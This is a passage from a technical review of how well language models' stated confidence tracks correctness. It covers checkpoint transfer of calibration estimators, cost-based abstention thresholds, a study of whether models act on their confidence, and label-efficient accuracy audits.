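The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on false answers, the researcher kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. Because the model usually got all ten samples right or all ten wrong, this filter removed nearly all the low targets, and the model learned to state 95% whatever the question. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from .554 to .509 and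 accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required the study to stop at that point.

The researcher then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to .774, compared with .501 for a control model trained on shuffled targets. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so ECE was still about .18. Simple binning would correct most of this error by replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77%.

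Accuracy remained low at 49.7%. It had fallen just as far with the filter in place, so training on false answers probably wasn't the main cause of the drop. The ranking also carried over only weakly to MMLU, where AUROC was .616.

The paper describes the method as compressing sample agreement, for which it reports an AUROC of .999. That figure is not a fair benchmark for the trained model because it comes from counting correct samples, which requires the reference answers. A user would instead count samples that match each other, and agreement measured this way can be high even when every sample is wrong.

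### Whether repairs last

A recalibration map records how scores relate to accuracy on one labelled set of questions. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 80% of the time in that set, but are right only 50% of the time on a new topic. The map will still return 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, lists calibration under such shifts among the field's open challenges.

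Trained confidence can also become miscalibrated on new questions. On new question sets, the ECE of Damani and colleagues' model rose from .03 to .21, about as much as the separate judge's, which rose from .07 to .24. The model's ranking of answers held up better, with an AUROC of .69 before and .68 after, while the judge's fell from .66 to .58. The model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same new question. Even after CalibSFT, ECE on general questions was between .17 and .19 with each of the five confidence rewards.

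The model itself can also change. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using publicly released pretraining checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from two Olmo 3 models and Marin 8B. They trained a small set of added weights to state confidence on early checkpoints, then attached those weights to later checkpoints that had learned more facts.

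A confidence signal can do well on later checkpoints just because easy questions stay easy. The researchers therefore also built contrast sets, which contain only questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answers correctly. A good signal should be higher for the checkpoint that is right. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA, first for the contrast sets and then for all questions. Agreement here is the total probability of an answer class, estimated from the ten most likely replies found in a search.

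| Confidence signal | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier checkpoint | .500 / .839 | .500 / .830 | .500 / .832 |
| Trained on earlier checkpoints | .748 / .880 | .806 / .834 | .688 / .860 |
| Agreement | .733 / .884 | .823 / .897 | .808 / .903 |
| Trained on the later checkpoints | .795 / .890 | .840 / .901 | .827 / .898 |

Copying the old confidence scores gave an AUROC above .8 on all questions, even though copied scores don't reflect what the model has learned since. Checking only the overall AUROC of a reused confidence estimator could therefore fail to show that it was out of date. The problem is clearest on the contrast sets for the largest model, where the estimator from earlier checkpoints scored .688, less than the .712 from simply assuming that the later of the two checkpoints is always right. The estimator still carried some information,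 because it favoured the correct checkpoint more often than not when the researchers weighted facts gained and facts lost equally.

Agreement has no trained component that can go out of date, which may be why it held up better on the two larger models. Training on several early checkpoints instead of one also helped, most of all for Marin, whose contrast-set AUROC rose from .642 to .806.

Estimators transferred better from early checkpoints to later ones than the reverse. An estimator trained on Olmo 3 7B 10% of the way through pretraining had an AUROC of .870 on the finished checkpoint, close to the .885 of an estimator trained on that checkpoint. The estimator trained on the finished checkpoint scored only .671 on the early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that features learned early tend to persist, while an estimator trained late may depend on features that the early checkpoint lacks.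 On biomedical questions, however, the advantage of training on the later checkpoints largely disappeared, and both estimators did poorly.

These are snapshots of single pretraining runs, and the comparisons above concern ranking. A new release of a commercial assistant may differ in its post-training as well as its knowledge, so its confidence could change more than it does between these snapshots. A developer who relies on recalibration should keep a set of labelled questions and retest whenever the model, prompt or kind of question changes.

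### When an answer is worth giving

Calibration matters most when a system has to decide whether to answer or to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_w$, abstaining costs $C_a$, and a correct answer costs nothing. Answering has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_w<C_a \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{C_a}{C_w}$$

If a wrong reply to a customer costs a company \$50 and passing the question to an employee costs \$5, the system should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 90%.

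Now suppose the model states 95% confidence, but only 81% of such answers are right. The company expects each answer to cost \$2.50, but the average is \$9.50, almost twice the cost of using the employee. Letting the model answer 1,000 such questions would cost \$4,500 more than giving them to the employee. Recalibration would lower the confidence to 81%, so the company would send the questions to the employee.

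The company could also leave the stated confidence uncorrected and raise the threshold. If dividing the log-odds by 2 corrects the signal, a threshold of 90% on the true chance of being correct becomes a threshold of about 98.8% on stated confidence. A model that never states more than 95% would then answer no questions, which is the right result if none of its confidence levels is reliable enough.

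### Whether models act on their own confidence

A developer might hope that a model will make this decision itself if the prompt explains the costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *c* should answer when

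$$c\geq\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The prompt did not give the threshold.

The researchers tested ten models released in 2025 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, appropriately, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. But they wrongly kept answering when their confidence was below the threshold. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

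Wang and colleagues then overrode the models' decisions by applying the threshold to the stated confidence. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. Scores are average points divided by 1 + *λ*.

| Model | Mean confidence | Decisions that match the threshold | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .888 | 40% | −.517 | −.169 |
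| GPT-5 mini | .670 | 26% | −.537 | −.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | .506 | 19% | −.688 | −.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | .761 | 12% | −.610 | −.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | .935 | 49% | −.790 | −.369 |

Applying the threshold improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero, which is what a system that refused every question would have scored. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero because its confidence was usually too low to pass the threshold. Qwen3-Next scored worst of these five because it stated high enough confidence in many wrong answers for them to pass. The improvement on this exam therefore mostly shows the benefit of abstaining, not that stated confidence identified answers worth giving.

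The science questions are better evidence that the confidence was useful, because the threshold produced scores above both zero and what the models achieved by making their own decisions. Averaged over all the penalties, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from .252 to .320 and Gemini 3 Flash's from .366 to .386.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* seems to contradict RiskEval. It found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 4, changing an internal activation linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

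Both results can hold, because a model may abstain mainly on the questions where its confidence is lowest, yet fail to move its cut-off when mistakes have worse consequences. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested made the opposite error of abstaining too readily, often after stating confidence of 90% or more. A developer should therefore set the cut-off in software outside the model, using confidence scores that have been tested on similar questions.

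### Ranking answers for review

The retrained Gemma model's confidence was poorly calibrated, but it ranked answers fairly well, so it could still help someone with limited time to check them. Of its answers to the 1,000 new trivia questions, 494 had a confidence of 5% and 498 had 95%. A reviewer who checked only the 5% group would have found about 384 of the roughly 500 errors, or 77%. Checking the same number of answers at random would have found about half. The reviewer would have found the same errors if the model had written "low" and "high" instead of percentages.

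However, the reviewer could not use those checks to estimate the model's overall accuracy or how many errors remained among the unchecked answers. Only 22% of the checked answers were right, because the reviewer chose the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

Choi and colleagues describe an audit that uses confidence to choose which answers to check without this bias. The auditor divides the answers into bands by stated confidence, draws a random sample from each band and marks the sampled answers. If band *j* contains a share $\pi_j$ of all answers, and its sample has accuracy $\hat\theta_j$, the estimate of overall accuracy is

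$$\hat\theta=\sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

Suppose 7,000 of 8,000 answers have high confidence and 1,000 have low confidence. The auditor checks 100 from each group and finds 90 and 40 correct. The estimated accuracy across all 8,000 answers is .875 × .90 + .125 × .40, or about 84%. An unweighted average would give 65%.

The weights correct for the sizes of the bands, so the estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are far from calibrated. It is more precise than an estimate from ordinary random sampling if the scores separate answers with different accuracies, and no better if they don't.

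Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, of which 80.54% were correct. They knew all the correct answers and simulated 5,000 audits in which the auditor saw only some of them. With 200 labels, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was 2.46 percentage points when each band received labels in proportion to the number of answers it contained. Dividing the labels equally between bands gave an error of 4.56 points, because it put too many labels in bands with few answers.

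With 200 labels, ordinary random sampling would have an error of about 2.8 points, and it would need about 250 labels to match the stratified audit. Grouping answers by confidence saved only about 50 labels. The stratified audit's typical error of 2.46 points gives a 95% interval that extends almost five points on either side of the estimate. To guarantee staying within five points 95% of the time, without relying on how the answers vary within each band, an auditor would need about 740 labels.

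Another way to save labels is to have a second model judge the answers and correct for its errors. If the judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers, a share *α* of wrong ones and a share *q* of all answers, the accuracy is

$$\theta=\frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

People still have to label some answers to estimate *s* and *α*, and the correction magnifies any error in those estimates when *s* and *α* are close. A judge that accepted every answer would judge about 80% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would reveal nothing about GPT-5.5's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, yet correcting for its errors would take about four times as many human labels as a direct random audit. Even if the judge's work were free, correction would need fewer human labels than a direct audit for only six of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro and none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro.
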